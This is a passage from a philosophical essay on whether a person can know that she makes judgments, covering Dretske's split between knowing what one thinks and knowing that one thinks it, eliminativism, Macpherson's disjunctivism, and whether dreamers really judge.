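Exclusion is hard to deny without changing the subject, since the hypothesis is that the agent makes no judgments. Someone could deny it by using "judgment" in a special sense, such as the assent of an immaterial will or a sentence stored in the brain. The woman might then make no "judgments" in that sense while still judging, in the ordinary sense, that it is raining. She would have to give up a theory of judging, as people gave up a theory of light, but she would still take things to be true. Showing that "judgment" is a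 bad category for science would not establish the hypothesis either. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such categories to weeds, which exist even though botanists have no use for them as a class.

Someone who adopts Kripke's sceptical solution has a less obvious way to reject Exclusion. He will say "I am judging that it is raining", and so appears to accept Instance. But on his view these words do not state a fact, so they do not contradict the claim that there are no facts about judging. He has changed what it means to say that someone judges. If we read Instance as stating a fact, as the Cartesian intends, he must deny Instance rather than Exclusion.

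Without Closure, the woman could know that she is judging, and see that this makes the hypothesis false, but be unable to know by this deduction that it is false. Fred Dretske, who rejects both Access and Closure, accepts that deduction can fail in this way. This position is uncomfortable because the woman would have to say that she is certainly judging, but that she cannot conclude from this that she has ever made a judgment. Thorpe allows that Closure may need refining, since a person might stop believing the premise before drawing the conclusion, but doubts that the refinements would make much difference to sceptical arguments. They are unlikely to block the deduction here because it is so short.

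| Premise denied | Is the hypothesis false? | Can one tell that it is false? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | Yes, if Instance is true | Perhaps, but only indirectly | Some other account of how we know our judgments, which may face a regress |
| 2. Instance, at every moment | No | No | Nobody can truly judge that the denial is correct |
| 3. Exclusion | Yes in the ordinary sense of "judgment", though perhaps not in the new one | Yes in the ordinary sense | The word "judgment", or talk about judging, has changed its meaning |
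| 4. Closure | Yes, if Instance is true | Not by this deduction | One can know that one is judging and be unable to conclude that judgments occur |

### Would everything seem the same?

The sceptic has a counter-argument. If the woman made no judgments, everything would seem to her just as it does now. If two situations seem exactly the same to her, she cannot tell which of them she is in. So she cannot tell that the hypothesis is false.

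She sees that if she is judging, the hypothesis is false. By Closure, if she could know that she is judging, she could know that the hypothesis is false. The sceptic has just argued that she cannot know that the hypothesis is false, and infers that she cannot know that she is judging. He needs Closure as much as the Cartesian does, so rejecting it would block this argument. Thorpe gives an argument of the same form about the external world: if I knew that I had hands, I could know that no demon had destroyed them, but I can't know that, so I don't know that I have hands.

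Sydney Shoemaker raised a similar problem about feelings in 1975. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, reconstructs it with what she calls "ersatz" states. An ersatz pain has the same causes and effects as a pain, including making a person judge that she is in pain, but it doesn't feel like anything. Shoemaker asked what right any of us would have to deny that our own pains are ersatz if such states were possible. He concluded that they are not possible. Macpherson sums up the worry by imagining a zombie, a creature with the same organisation as a human being but no feelings, which is convinced that it has feelings just as you are convinced that you do.

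This story is harder to tell about judging, because the zombie's conviction is itself a judgment, or at least a belief. If "it seems to her that she is judging" means that she judges that she is, then it can't seem that way to an agent who makes no judgments. On that reading, the sceptic can't say that she mistakes something else for judging, unless the mistake is a standing belief that she never judges to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, C. D. Broad raised a similar objection in 1925 to the claim that there are no mental states, because that claim appears to presuppose misjudgments, which are themselves mental states. To avoid this problem, the sceptic needs seemings that aren't judgments. For example, the words "I have concluded that it is raining" might run through the woman's head, along with a feeling of conviction.

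The sceptic must also say what our apparent judgments lack that real ones would have. Many philosophers think that a state is a belief largely because of its causes and effects. If the same is true of judging, then a state that evidence brings about, that the woman uses as a premise in reasoning and that sends her to fetch an umbrella is a judgment. One can at least try to imagine a state that has the causes and effects of pain without the feeling, but it is less clear that a judgment has anything beyond its causes and effects that could be removed. The sceptic could answer that content would be missing, since content may depend on an agent's history or surroundings as well as on what goes on inside her. But then the hypothesis requires either an agent with a very strange history or a general argument against content like the ones that Wright discusses.

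Even if it were possible for an agent to make no judgments while everything seemed the same to her, someone who *is* judging might still be able to tell that she is. In Boghossian's example, a man looks at a coin in his hand and knows that it is a dime. He may know this without having checked for counterfeit money nearby or being able to distinguish a real dime from every imaginable fake. On this view of knowledge, he has to exclude only the possibilities relevant in his situation. Making no judgments at all is a far-fetched possibility for the woman at her window, unlike the state she will be in a second later as the sky clears.

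Macpherson is dissatisfied with such replies because they show only that *if* our circumstances are favourable, then we know. She thinks we know unconditionally that we have experiences. Her own reply draws on disjunctivism, a theory of perception on which seeing a table and hallucinating one are different kinds of mental state, even if the person who is hallucinating can't tell that she isn't seeing.

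Macpherson proposes something similar for introspecting an experience. If someone has a visual experience and judges that she is having it, the experience is literally part of her judgment. If she has no such experience, she can't make that judgment, because part of it is missing. She may instead be in a state that she can't distinguish from the judgment by reflection, which Macpherson calls a "pseudo-judgment".

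Macpherson applies her theory to Anton's syndrome, a condition in which blind people insist that they can see. One patient, H. S., heard a doctor opening and shutting a pair of scissors and asked whether they were scissors. When the doctor asked whether she saw them, she answered "Only vaguely. I guessed a little." He silently hid them under the table, and she described the handles and the blades and said that she was seeing them. The usual explanation is that such patients have visual experiences, or something like them, which they take for sight. Macpherson doubts this, partly because blind people with another condition, Charles Bonnet syndrome, have vivid visual hallucinations without believing that they can see. In one study, 49 patients (82%) said that they were always immediately aware that their hallucinations were unreal. Macpherson suggests that patients like H. S. have no visual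 experience and confabulate one from sounds, questions and general knowledge. On her theory, they do not judge that they are having a visual experience, so they make no false judgment about it.

If Macpherson is right, some real people seem to make a certain judgment but do not make it. But it is simpler to say that the patients judge falsely, and Macpherson concedes that she could probably call pseudo-judgments a second kind of judgment without giving up anything essential. H. S.'s answers also mix confident claims with admitted guesses. The syndrome is weak evidence that anything can pass for a judgment without being one. It is no evidence that *every* apparent judgment might be like that, since H. S. seems to judge perfectly well that someone is talking to her.

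Macpherson's more useful point here is that someone may be unable to tell two situations apart while in one of them, yet able to do so while in the other. Someone who is very drunk may be unable to tell that he is not sober, but a sober person can still tell that she is sober. Bernard Williams made the same point about ordinary dreams. Macpherson's most extreme example is death. The dead can't tell that they are dead, but that gives the living no reason to doubt that they are alive. These examples work because the condition itself takes away the ability to notice it.

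The sceptic's second premise is therefore false if it means that an agent who can't detect the bad situation from the inside can't recognise the good one either. An agent that makes no judgments can't work out that it makes none, because working something out requires judging. But that gives no reason to think that the woman can't tell that she is judging.

The sceptic may answer that nothing seems any way to the dead, whereas everything seems to his imagined agent just as it does to the woman. Macpherson answers this objection for experiences by arguing that the experience is present in the person's mind in the good case and missing in the bad case, so the two cases differ in what it is like to be in them even if the person in the bad case can't tell. Her theory covers only states that there is something it is like to be in. To use the same response for judging, one would have to show that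 judging affects what the thinker's mind is like, beyond the effect of the words and images that come with it. Even without that, the disjunctivist has shown that the sceptic's conclusion does not follow from his premises, though not which of the two situations anyone is in.

### Cognitive suicide

Many philosophers have tried to dispose of the sceptic more quickly, by arguing that anyone who puts forward his view refutes it. Baker (1987), in *Saving Belief*, called this "the threat of cognitive suicide", and argued more generally that all our attempts to understand things need concepts like belief. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg, who thinks neuroscience has strengthened eliminativism, lists this sort of paradox as one of the three main reasons philosophers resist the view. Another is the apparent evidence of introspection.

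Devitt sets out a simple version of the charge. The eliminativist sincerely says "There are no beliefs", so she believes that there are no beliefs. Her view therefore requires at least one belief to exist, so it is incoherent.

Devitt thinks this argument begs the question at the second step. An eliminativist who rejects all talk of belief won't describe her own state of mind as a belief. She owes us some other description of what she is doing when she defends her theory, and Devitt thinks no eliminativist has come close to providing one. But that makes her view implausible, not incoherent. Patricia Churchland gives a well-known parallel, set in a time when everyone thinks living things are alive because they contain a "vital spirit". Someone denies that vital spirit exists. Her opponents reply that if she were right, she would be dead and her words would be meaningless noise, but in saying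 this they assume the theory she rejects.

The charge is weak even if we describe people in the ordinary way, at least if it assumes that asserting something requires believing it. A woman who tells a child that it is raining, when she can see that it is dry, asserts something she doesn't believe. Adding the word "sincerely" excludes such cases, but only by assuming the belief that the argument was meant to establish.

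Boghossian has a more sophisticated argument, which Devitt also discusses. Eliminativists about content hold that sentences like "this thought means that it is raining" are all in error, or, as they would naturally put it, all false. But a sentence can be false only if some condition would make it true, and having such a condition is the core of having a content. Eliminativists therefore seem committed to saying that some sentences have contents in order to say that nothing does. Boghossian concludes that eliminativism about content is "not merely implausible, it is incoherent".

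Devitt replies that someone who denies that contents exist doesn't have to call the sentences false. If she has given up explaining language in terms of truth, she will have some other way of criticising a sentence, perhaps by saying that evidence disconfirms it. Finding the right word is a small part of explaining language without truth conditions. Devitt himself thinks the evidence so far strongly favours the existence of contents, but he regards the question as empirical.

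His reply succeeds against the claim that eliminativism is contradictory. But the eliminativist still faces an awkward question about what replaces judging. Suppose future scientists describe a state, call it "schmudging", in which people respond to evidence, settle questions and act on the answers. If an eliminativist could accept her own theory by schmudging it, schmudging may be so similar to judging that we should say scientists have discovered what judging is, as physicists did with light. If schmudging is nothing like taking something to be true, it is hard to see in what sense she has accepted a theory. Schmudging may also fall somewhere between these two cases. Stich, who once defended eliminativism, came to think that there is no principled way to decide how wrong a theory has to be before we should say that the things it describes do not exist.

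### Why the hypothesis could be true even though nobody can truly judge it

Let N be the claim that nobody ever makes a judgment. N cannot be true while somebody judges it, because that person has then made a judgment. But N could still be true if nobody judged anything. To show that N is false, we need to add that somebody has made a judgment, which Instance supplies.

The same gap appears in more ordinary cases. Nobody can say "nobody is speaking" aloud and be right, but it may well be true in a sleeping village. Before life began, there were no judgments on Earth and nobody there to judge that there were none. Macpherson mentions the view that a person can entertain the thought "I do not exist" but can't have a true belief that she does not exist. Even if this view is correct, it doesn't follow that she will always exist.

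So the woman can't refute the hypothesis just by trying to judge that it is true and noticing that she would be wrong. If her attempt succeeds, the hypothesis is false, but the sceptic doubts that such attempts ever succeed. She does learn that if she manages to judge the matter either way, she should judge that there are judgments, because making either judgment would make that true.

An agent that makes no judgments could not judge that it makes none. It could produce the sentence "I make no judgments", as a recording could, and the sentence might be true, but the agent would not take it to be true. Somebody else could discover that the agent makes no judgments by studying how it works or how it came to be. If the hypothesis were true of everyone, nobody could discover it.

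## Knowing what one thinks without knowing that one thinks it

Fred Dretske doesn't doubt that people make judgments, but he denies Access. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It* (2003), he claims that introspection reveals the content of a thought but not the fact that one is thinking it. On his view, the woman at her window can learn by introspection what she thinks, namely that it is raining. If she also knows that she thinks it, she knows this in some other way.

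In his later papers, Dretske restricts the claim to conscious thoughts in which a person accepts something as true, which include judgments but not hopes. In a passage that Roche and Roche quote in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus* (2017), he writes that forty years earlier he would have thought the view implausible, and that his other commitments had led him to it.

Many people told Dretske that his claim was worse than implausible. They said that if you know by introspection that it is peanuts you are thinking about, then you must know by introspection that you are thinking about peanuts, and that denying this makes no sense. Dretske answers them with three cases, changing the case each time to meet an objection.

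### A child and two telephone calls

Dretske describes Suzy, a three-year-old who has beliefs but doesn't yet understand what it is to believe something. Anyone who wants to know whether she thinks the dog is loose can ask her, "Is the dog loose?" Her answer may be wrong about the dog, but it is a very good guide to what she thinks. Dretske concludes that Suzy knows what she thinks but not that she thinks it, since she has no idea what thinking is.

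The objection is that this uses "knows what" too loosely. Suppose the answer to a hard problem is 24, and 24 also happens to be the number on the board. A pupil who reads the board knows what number is on it, but she doesn't know the answer to the problem. Similarly, Suzy may know the proposition that the dog is loose as "what I told Mommy", but she can't know it as "what I think". Dretske concedes that although Suzy knows, *of* what she thinks, that it is the proposition that the dog is loose, she doesn't know *that this is what she thinks*.

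He therefore turns to an adult who has the relevant concepts. Clyde's friend Harold phones to say that he is going on vacation for two weeks, and Clyde hears every word clearly. Clyde doesn't know that several practical jokers like to call him and imitate Harold, so well that he can't tell their voices from Harold's. This time the caller really is Harold. Clyde believes this with good reason, but he doesn't know it, because for all he can hear the caller could have been one of the jokers. Yet if someone asks him what Harold said, he will answer correctly and explain that he heard Harold say it. Dretske thinks Clyde knows what Harold said without knowing that it was Harold who said it. Unlike Suzy, Clyde understands the description "what Harold said" and rightly believes that it fits what he heard.

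Critics reply that all Clyde strictly knows is what the *caller* said. Clyde doesn't know that the caller was Harold, so he doesn't know that what *Harold* said was that he was going on vacation. Dretske rejects this strict standard. He thinks he can see that your car has a flat tyre without knowing that the car is yours, as long as he correctly and reasonably believes that it is. But he wants to convince even people who accept the standard, so he changes the case once more.

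In the last version, Clyde is suspicious and traces the call to a telephone that only Harold can use. Now he knows both what Harold said and that it was Harold who said it, so the critics have nothing to object to. But he knows the first by hearing it and the second by tracing the call. Similarly, a baseball fan can see Lou hit a home run but need a programme to find out that the batter is Lou. Perhaps, then, a person can know what she thinks by introspection, and know in some other way that she thinks it.

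The comparison is less close than it looks, because Clyde can hear that somebody is saying something, even though he can't hear who. Introspection is supposed not to reveal the corresponding fact about a thought, which is that somebody is thinking it. The parallel would be better if, for all Clyde can hear, the sounds on the line could be coming from a machine that strings words together at random. He could repeat the words, but they would be what somebody had said only if somebody had said something, and he would need the trace to find that out.

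Dretske's claim still makes sense if we read it as a conditional: *given* that the woman is thinking something, she can tell by introspection that her thought is that it is raining. He describes introspection in much the same way. He also says that he aims in the paper to show only that his hypothesis is intelligible, not that it is true. The three cases show that it is intelligible, but they give no reason to think that people are actually in Clyde's position with respect to their own thoughts. Dretske's main support for this claim is a comparison with measuring instruments.

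### What a thermometer shows

When a thermometer's pointer stands at 70, the thermometer represents the temperature as 70°F, perhaps wrongly. Looking at the pointer shows how the device represents the temperature, but not whether it is a thermometer at all rather than, say, a badly designed wind gauge. It represents temperature because people gave it the job of indicating temperature, which is a fact about its makers and users. A label could reveal that fact, but Dretske notes that brains have no such labels.

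He thinks that brain states represent things in the same way, except that evolution or learning gives them their jobs. In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann illustrates the theory with a frog. In the past, frogs' brains entered a certain state when a fly passed, and frogs that snapped in that state caught flies. Later frogs therefore evolved to snap whenever they are in it. The state now represents a passing fly, even when something else sets it off. Without this history, the same state would represent nothing.

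Dretske's theory is a form of content externalism, the view that what a state represents, or whether it represents anything, depends partly on its relations to the world or its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) sets out the best-known argument for externalism, a thought experiment about a planet called Twin Earth. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O but a different compound that looks and tastes the same. A man called Oscar on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth both say "water is scrumptious". Although neither knows any chemistry and nothing inside them differs, Oscar is thinking about water and his double is thinking about the other liquid.

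Externalism seems to conflict with introspective self-knowledge. Suppose, to simplify, that nobody can think about peanuts unless peanuts exist or once existed. Someone who knew by introspection that she was thinking about peanuts could then work out, without looking, that peanuts exist or once existed. Since she obviously can't find that out by introspection, critics conclude that externalism is false. Dretske answers that she knows by introspection only that it is peanuts she is thinking about. She may have to investigate the world to know that she is thinking about them, just as Clyde had to investigate to know that the caller was Harold.

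The Twin Earth argument doesn't support this answer very well. Oscar's double also has a thought, but a different one. If anything, the example threatens knowledge of *what* one thinks, which Dretske wants to keep. To threaten knowledge *that* one thinks, he needs the stronger claim that a state exactly like the woman's could have no content at all. His own theory implies this, because a duplicate of her brain state with no history would represent nothing. But one can accept the Twin Earth argument without accepting that theory, and Dretske admits that the comparison with instruments won't persuade anyone who isn't already sympathetic to it.

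Externalism also has little to do with judging in particular. "She knows that she thinks it" may mean that she knows she is in *some* state with a content, or that she knows her attitude is judging and not wondering or hoping. Dretske treats the two together. But externalism is a theory of where contents come from, and a hope that it is raining gets its content in the same way as a judgment that it is raining, so externalism can't explain why she would be unable to tell the hope from the judgment.

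### Knowing something without knowing what follows from it

If the woman knows by introspection that she is thinking that it is raining, it seems she can deduce that she is thinking something. Dretske has to block this deduction, and does so by rejecting Closure, a principle the Cartesian's four-premise argument also relies on. His reason for rejecting it comes from his general theory of knowledge, not from anything special about minds.

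As Grundmann explains the theory, a person knows something only if a state that carries the information causes her to believe it. In an early paper, Dretske holds that a state carries the information that p if it would not have occurred had p been false. To apply the test, we consider the situation most like the actual one in which p is false. Suppose someone sees a table. If there had been no table in front of her, she would have seen bare floor instead, so her experience carries the information that there is a table. If there is a table, then she isn't a disembodied brain in a world without tables, which a scientist is deceiving with a false experience of one. But if she were such a brain, she would still have this experience, so it doesn't carry the information that she isn't. She knows that there is a table, but she doesn't know on the same basis that no scientist is deceiving her about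 it.

Dretske can say the same about the woman's thought. If she had been thinking something else, her brain would have been in a different state, so the state carries information about what she thinks. But the same state might have occurred without its history and represented nothing, so it doesn't carry the information that she is thinking.

The result depends on how one defines information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske himself used a different definition, on which a state r carries the information that p if the probability of p given r is 1. Grundmann credits Christoph Jäger with noticing that this definition supports Closure. If q follows from p, then q is at least as probable as p, so whatever makes p certain makes q certain too. On this definition, any state that gave the woman the information that she was thinking about rain would also give her the information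 that she was thinking.

Dretske only has to reject a principle stronger than Closure, that if a person knows something on a certain basis, she knows whatever follows from it on the same basis. Closure itself leaves open how she knows the conclusion of a deduction. The Clyde who traces the call is no counterexample to Closure, since he knows everything he needs to know, even though he can't learn all of it by listening.

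Dretske gives everyday examples of the same kind. He can see that there are cookies in the jar, and cookies are physical objects, but he can't *see* that there is a physical world, because an imaginary jar may look just like a real one. He can remember that he had granola for breakfast, but he can't *remember* that the past is real and that the universe did not begin a few moments ago, complete with false memories. He calls such claims "limiting propositions" and tends to doubt that we know them at all. He counts the claim that we have thoughts and experiences among them.

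But rejecting the stronger principle also weakens his case against Access. Suppose the woman can't know by introspection that any of her states has a content. If she is judging that it is raining, one of them does. Someone who accepted the stronger principle could conclude that she can't know by introspection that she is judging either, but Dretske can't. As far as his theory of knowledge goes, she might know by introspection that she is judging, and not merely hoping, that it is raining, just as he knows by sight that there are cookies in the jar.

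### Rocks and crocks

In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003), Dretske approaches the question through consciousness. His zombies aren't conscious of anything. He grants that you know you are not one and asks only how you know.

You can't learn that you are seeing something by looking at it. The newspaper in front of you stays the same when you close your eyes, so nothing about it indicates that you are seeing it. Likewise, although you can feel the difference between smooth glass and rough sandpaper, you can't feel the difference between feeling the glass and not feeling it.

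Dretske argues that you can't learn that you aren't a zombie just from your pains and itches, even though a zombie has none. He illustrates this with an invented word, "crock", which means a rock that you see. If you were a zombie, there would be no crocks, because you would see nothing. So if you knew that there was a crock in your garden, you could conclude that you weren't a zombie. But a crock looks exactly like a rock, and to know that it is a crock you must already know that you are seeing it.

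He argues that pain is similar. If you take away your awareness of a pain, you are left with what he calls "protopain", which on his theory is a bodily condition, such as an injury, that a zombie could also have. Since protopain has every property that you are aware of when you are in pain, you can't tell from anything you are aware of that you are feeling a pain and don't merely have a protopain.

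The example also applies to judging. The woman now takes the proposition that it is raining to be true, and in that respect the proposition is like a crock. But a minute ago she was only entertaining the same proposition. She cannot tell from the proposition itself whether she is judging it to be true or only entertaining it.

Dretske denies that people are aware of their own mental states, so on his view a person can't find out that she is judging by being aware of the judging itself. He finds out that there is beer in the fridge by seeing a bottle and recognising it by its look. But when he knows that he is seeing an ant, he finds no second object, his seeing of the ant, that he could recognise by its features. He suspects that people who think otherwise are confusing awareness of the *fact* that they see something with awareness of their seeing. Awareness of the fact doesn't explain how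 they know it, because being aware of a fact is just knowing it.

Some philosophers offered Dretske a quicker answer. If zombies have no beliefs, then nobody can falsely believe that she isn't a zombie, so everyone who believes it knows it. Dretske, who thinks that knowledge has something to do with reliability, calls this the right place to look but doesn't accept the answer. He thinks a belief that can't be false still needs grounds. Suppose that some physical condition is necessary for life, and that someone believes, on no evidence, that her body meets it. She can't be wrong, since otherwise she would be dead, but she doesn't know it. Dretske's later essay *I think I think, therefore I am* (2011) applies this to Descartes. Anyone who thinks that she thinks is right, but without a reason for thinking so, she can't use this belief to prove that she exists.

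Dretske seems less committed by the end of the paper to his concession that we know we are not zombies. He says it is right to be suspicious when people insist that we know this but nobody can say how, and that perhaps our conviction that we know it directly is a confusion.

### Whether the information is missing

Grundmann thinks most of us are convinced that we know that we have thoughts, what we think and what attitude we take towards it, all without observing ourselves from outside. He says that if Dretske were right that externalism conflicts with this conviction, we should give up externalism rather than the conviction. But he doesn't believe that they conflict.

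Grundmann agrees that the woman's brain state doesn't itself carry the information that it represents something. But he argues that the role the state plays in her, such as making her fetch an umbrella, does carry this information. On Dretske's theory, the state came to play this role because earlier states like it indicated rain. Without that history, the state would have no content and would not make her fetch an umbrella. So its role passes Dretske's test for carrying the information that the state has a content. Grundmann adds that judgments and perceptions arise in different parts of the cognitive system, so something in her may also carry information about her attitude.

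An obvious objection is that a state could have the role without the history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate's states would do everything that the person's do, but they would have no history and therefore, according to Dretske's theory, no content. Grundmann answers that this situation is far too unlike ours to matter. Dretske himself sets aside remote possibilities when he says that you can learn that a table is there by seeing it, even though a demon could produce the same experience.

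Grundmann's reply shows that Dretske was too quick to claim that nothing inside a person indicates that she is thinking, but it doesn't show that she knows she is thinking. On Dretske's theory, the information must also *cause* her belief that she is judging, and Grundmann doesn't show that it does. Alvin Goldman's doubt that a simple mechanism could detect the causal relations that make a state a belief is a difficulty here too. Dretske could also object that she isn't aware of the role her brain state plays, so it can't be a ground for her belief.

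This last objection would also count against his own view, because she isn't aware of the brain state that carries the information about *what* she thinks either. A thermometer's owner can look at the pointer, but she has never seen that state. If she can know what she thinks through information she doesn't notice, she should be able to know that she thinks it in the same way.

### Authority without a privileged method

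In his later papers, Dretske holds that when someone introspects her thought that it is raining, the object she is aware of is the proposition that it is raining. Roche and Roche, in *Authority without privilege* (2021), argue that this doesn't help. Their account of what Dretske means by knowing "what" one thinks and knowing "that" one thinks it helps explain why.

Both halves of his view seem to be about the same proposition, since the full answer to "What does she think?" is "She thinks that it is raining". They suggest that the difference lies in emphasis, and the earlier paper illustrates this with one of Dretske's own stories. A bachelor who likes his freedom will inherit a fortune if he is married by thirty. He marries Bertha, an archaeologist who spends eleven months of every year abroad. He *married* Bertha to get the money, but he married *Bertha* because she would be away. Likewise,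 the woman may know that she thinks it is *raining*, rather than snowing, without knowing that she *thinks* it, rather than hopes or fears it. On Dretske's view, she needs evidence that rules out the alternatives in each case.

Dretske argues that introspection can't rule out hoping or fearing because a proposition isn't evidence of anything. If the television news reports that it is snowing in Miami, the proposition that it is snowing in Miami doesn't indicate that anyone reported it. Roche and Roche point out that such a proposition can't rule out the other alternatives either. Suppose a friend of the woman knows that she is thinking something, and he happens to be thinking that it is raining. He is aware of the same proposition as she is, but this doesn't tell him that she is thinking about rain and not about her tax form. If she knows only that she is thinking something, and is aware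 of the proposition, she is no better off than he is. She would be better off if she were also aware of *her own* awareness of it, but Dretske denies that there is any such awareness.

If a person's evidence can include only things she is aware of, Dretske's argument rules out introspective knowledge of what she thinks as well as knowledge that she thinks it. If unnoticed facts about her brain count too, he has no clear reason to allow the first kind of knowledge and deny the second. He has shown that it is coherent to separate the two, but not that introspection gives us one without the other.

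Roche and Roche recommend giving up both kinds of privileged knowledge and keeping a more modest kind of authority, which they find in Dretske's remarks about a child like Suzy. If we want to know whether she thinks her father is home, we should ask her whether he is home. Her "yes" indicates that she thinks so, while her mother's "yes" does not. Drivers consult a fuel gauge for the same reason, since it indicates whether the tank is full even though it has no knowledge.

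This authority doesn't require her answers to be perfectly reliable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone who says "yes, it's raining" thinks so, and that the chance that the woman thinks it is raining is 60% if her friend does and 30% if he doesn't. If she says "yes", there is a 90% chance that she thinks it is raining. If he says "yes" instead, and his answer bears on her view only through what he thinks, the chance is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 57%. The numbers are invented, but Roche and Roche prove that, under quite general conditions, her "yes" makes it more likely than his does that she thinks it is raining.

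They extend this authority to the fact that she thinks it, since she would not have said "yes" if she had suspended judgment. This explains well why other people should consult her, but it doesn't explain how *she* knows anything about her thoughts, just as the gauge's connection with the tank doesn't give the gauge knowledge. It also doesn't count against the no-judgment hypothesis, because her "yes" is a guide to her judgments only if she makes some.

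### Scepticism about the internal world

Byrne, in *Skepticism about the Internal World*, turns Dretske's question into an argument that we know nothing about our own minds. He first considers a familiar argument that we know nothing about our surroundings. On this argument, our only evidence about our surroundings is our sensory experience, and we could have the same experience in a dream. He thinks the first premise is weak. A dog can know by sight that there is a rabbit behind a tree, although it probably knows nothing about its own experiences. If dogs don't need evidence about their experiences to know about their surroundings, people don't either.

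The argument about the mind starts from how people answer questions about themselves. Someone reading about a baseball game can find out that she is reading a newspaper by turning her attention from the game to the newspaper. But if you ask her whether she sees a cat, she looks for a cat, and she can't turn her attention from the cat to her seeing. On the transparency method, she likewise answers whether she believes that it is raining by considering whether it is raining. Her evidence therefore seems to be about the world and not about her mind. That evidence fits equally well with what Byrne calls the mindless hypothesis, on which she behaves just as she does but has no mind. The argument concludes that she doesn't know that she believes that it is raining.

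An objection like Broad's, that *seeming* to have a mind is already a mental state, fails because if she had no mind, nothing would seem any way to her. The sceptic can also grant that she knows about the rain, which requires a mind, because he denies only that she knows she has a mind, not that she has one.

Byrne thinks we surely know a great deal about our own minds, and he doesn't want to convince anyone of the conclusion. He takes the argument to show how obscure this knowledge is. One doubtful step is the assumption that facts about the world are the woman's evidence for what she believes. When she mistook the sprinkler's drops for rain, she couldn't have had rain as evidence, because there was none. But if someone had asked her then whether she thought it was raining, she could have answered "yes" and been right.

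## Dreaming that one judges

Dreams are harder to dismiss than the no-judgment hypothesis, which can seem too far-fetched to worry about. Sosa (2005) points out in *Dreams and Skeptics* that deceiving demons are a remote possibility, but anyone could easily be dreaming. If dreamers only seem to judge, the woman spends part of most nights in a state much like the one the no-judgment sceptic describes.

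Suppose a woman falls asleep at her desk and dreams that she walks to the window, sees umbrellas in the street and concludes that it is raining. She makes a judgment in the dream, but it is less clear that she actually makes one while asleep at her desk.

### Two views of dreaming

According to the orthodox theory, as Gregory (2024) describes it in *Content determination in dreams supports the imagination theory*, she did. She hallucinated the umbrellas and came to believe that it was raining. According to the imagination model, which Ernest Sosa and Jonathan Ichikawa defend, she had mental images of umbrellas and imagined that it was raining, and she imagined her conclusion too. The two theories can be mixed. Colin McGinn, for instance, thinks that dreamers have images instead of hallucinations but form real beliefs about them. Only the dispute about beliefs matters to whether dreamers judge.

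In *Sueños y filosofía* ("Dreams and philosophy", 2005), Sosa distinguishes what happens *in* a dream from what happens *while* someone dreams. If a lion chases me in my dream, it doesn't follow that a lion chases me while I dream. And if there is a thunderstorm outside my bedroom while I dream, it doesn't follow that there is thunder in my dream. Sosa holds that the distinction also applies to thoughts, although most people assume that whatever they think in a dream they also think while dreaming. He uses "affirmation" for conscious assent to a proposition, which is what "judgment" has meant here, and holds that people don't affirm things while dreaming, just as they don't run from lions while dreaming.

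### The case for the imagination model

One of his reasons is that people keep their beliefs when they fall asleep. The woman goes to bed knowing that she will be there for hours and roughly where her shoes are. She still knows this while she dreams, so it is hard to see how she could also believe that she is running from a lion. Ichikawa argues similarly that if dream beliefs were real beliefs, dreamers would either contradict themselves on a huge scale or drop long-standing beliefs for no reason.

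Gregory also argues that waking up is hard to explain if dreamers really believe what they dream. Suppose he dreams that he is an accountant on holiday at a tropical resort. The dream would look the same if he were a podiatrist on the same beach, so he can't have based a belief about his profession on what he seemed to see. If some loose train of thought produced the belief, another would have to restore his belief that he is a philosopher before he woke, and something similar would have to happen every time he had such a dream. If he only imagined being an accountant, he never stopped believing that he was a philosopher, so no belief has to be restored.

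These are good arguments about belief, but they show much less about judgment. The woman's momentary mistake about the sprinkler left her settled view of the pane unchanged, and a dreamer might make judgments like that all night. They would pass as the dream moved on, and she would not need to reason her way out of them. Sosa recognizes this, comparing the dreamer to someone who sincerely disavows a prejudice but still has it. He allows that the dreamer might consciously affirm that a lion is chasing her while keeping her stored belief that she is in bed.

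Sosa uses guilt to argue that dreamers don't affirm things either. If a man really chose to commit a crime while dreaming, being asleep shouldn't excuse the choice, just as sudden paralysis doesn't make someone innocent if it only stops him from carrying out a wicked intention. Drunkenness might reduce a person's responsibility, but we think a dreamer bears none at all, just as we don't blame a storyteller for crimes he commits as a character in his own story. Sosa concludes that the dreamer's choices aren't real choices, and he treats affirmations the same way.

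This argument does concern acts, but it fits choosing better than judging. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* attributes a different explanation to Augustine, who worried about his sexual dreams and decided that they happened to him and were not things he did. A judgment can happen to someone in this way. For example, a person who sees rain through a window doesn't decide to conclude that it is raining. So a dreamer might really judge that there is a lion behind her and be as blameless as if she had judged nothing.

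According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), Ichikawa also argues that dream beliefs have no proper connection with perception and don't lead to action, so they lack the role that makes a state a belief. But lying still is poor evidence that a dreamer has judged nothing, because the body loses nearly all muscle tone during REM sleep, the stage from which sleepers most often report dreams when woken. Patients with REM-sleep behaviour disorder keep their muscle tone, and they run or fight off attackers in ways that often match the dreams they later report. Perhaps ordinary dreamers would do the same if they could move. The patients' movements don't show that they judge that someone is attacking them, though, because people also move about when they are pretending.

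### The case for the orthodox view

People wake from nightmares distressed and then relieved, which is easy to understand if they believed while dreaming that they were in danger. Ichikawa replies that the fear comes from states that only appear to be beliefs. The reply is reasonable, since films frighten people who know they are in a cinema, but people are rarely relieved to find that a film wasn't real.

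Dreamers also seem to reason. Hamdo (2025), in *Imagination and belief in dreams*, discusses a study by Richard Wolman and Miloslava Kozmová, who found many examples of structured thought in dream reports, from simple cause and effect to abstract inference. Hamdo objects that such reports depend on memory, and that the study doesn't separate ordinary dreams from those in which people know they are dreaming. Reports of inference in dreams also don't favor either theory. Both predict them, since one can imagine drawing an inference.

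Sosa's argument about dream experiences can also be used to argue that dream beliefs are real. He says that if dream experiences were real and dream beliefs were not, every sleeper would be massively irrational, because she would have an experience just like being chased but neither believe she was in danger nor intend to escape. He infers that the experiences aren't real either. Someone who is surer that the experiences are real can instead infer that the beliefs are real too.

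So the imagination model is plausible for standing beliefs and much less secure for momentary judgments, which are what Sosa needs it to cover.

### From affirming to being awake

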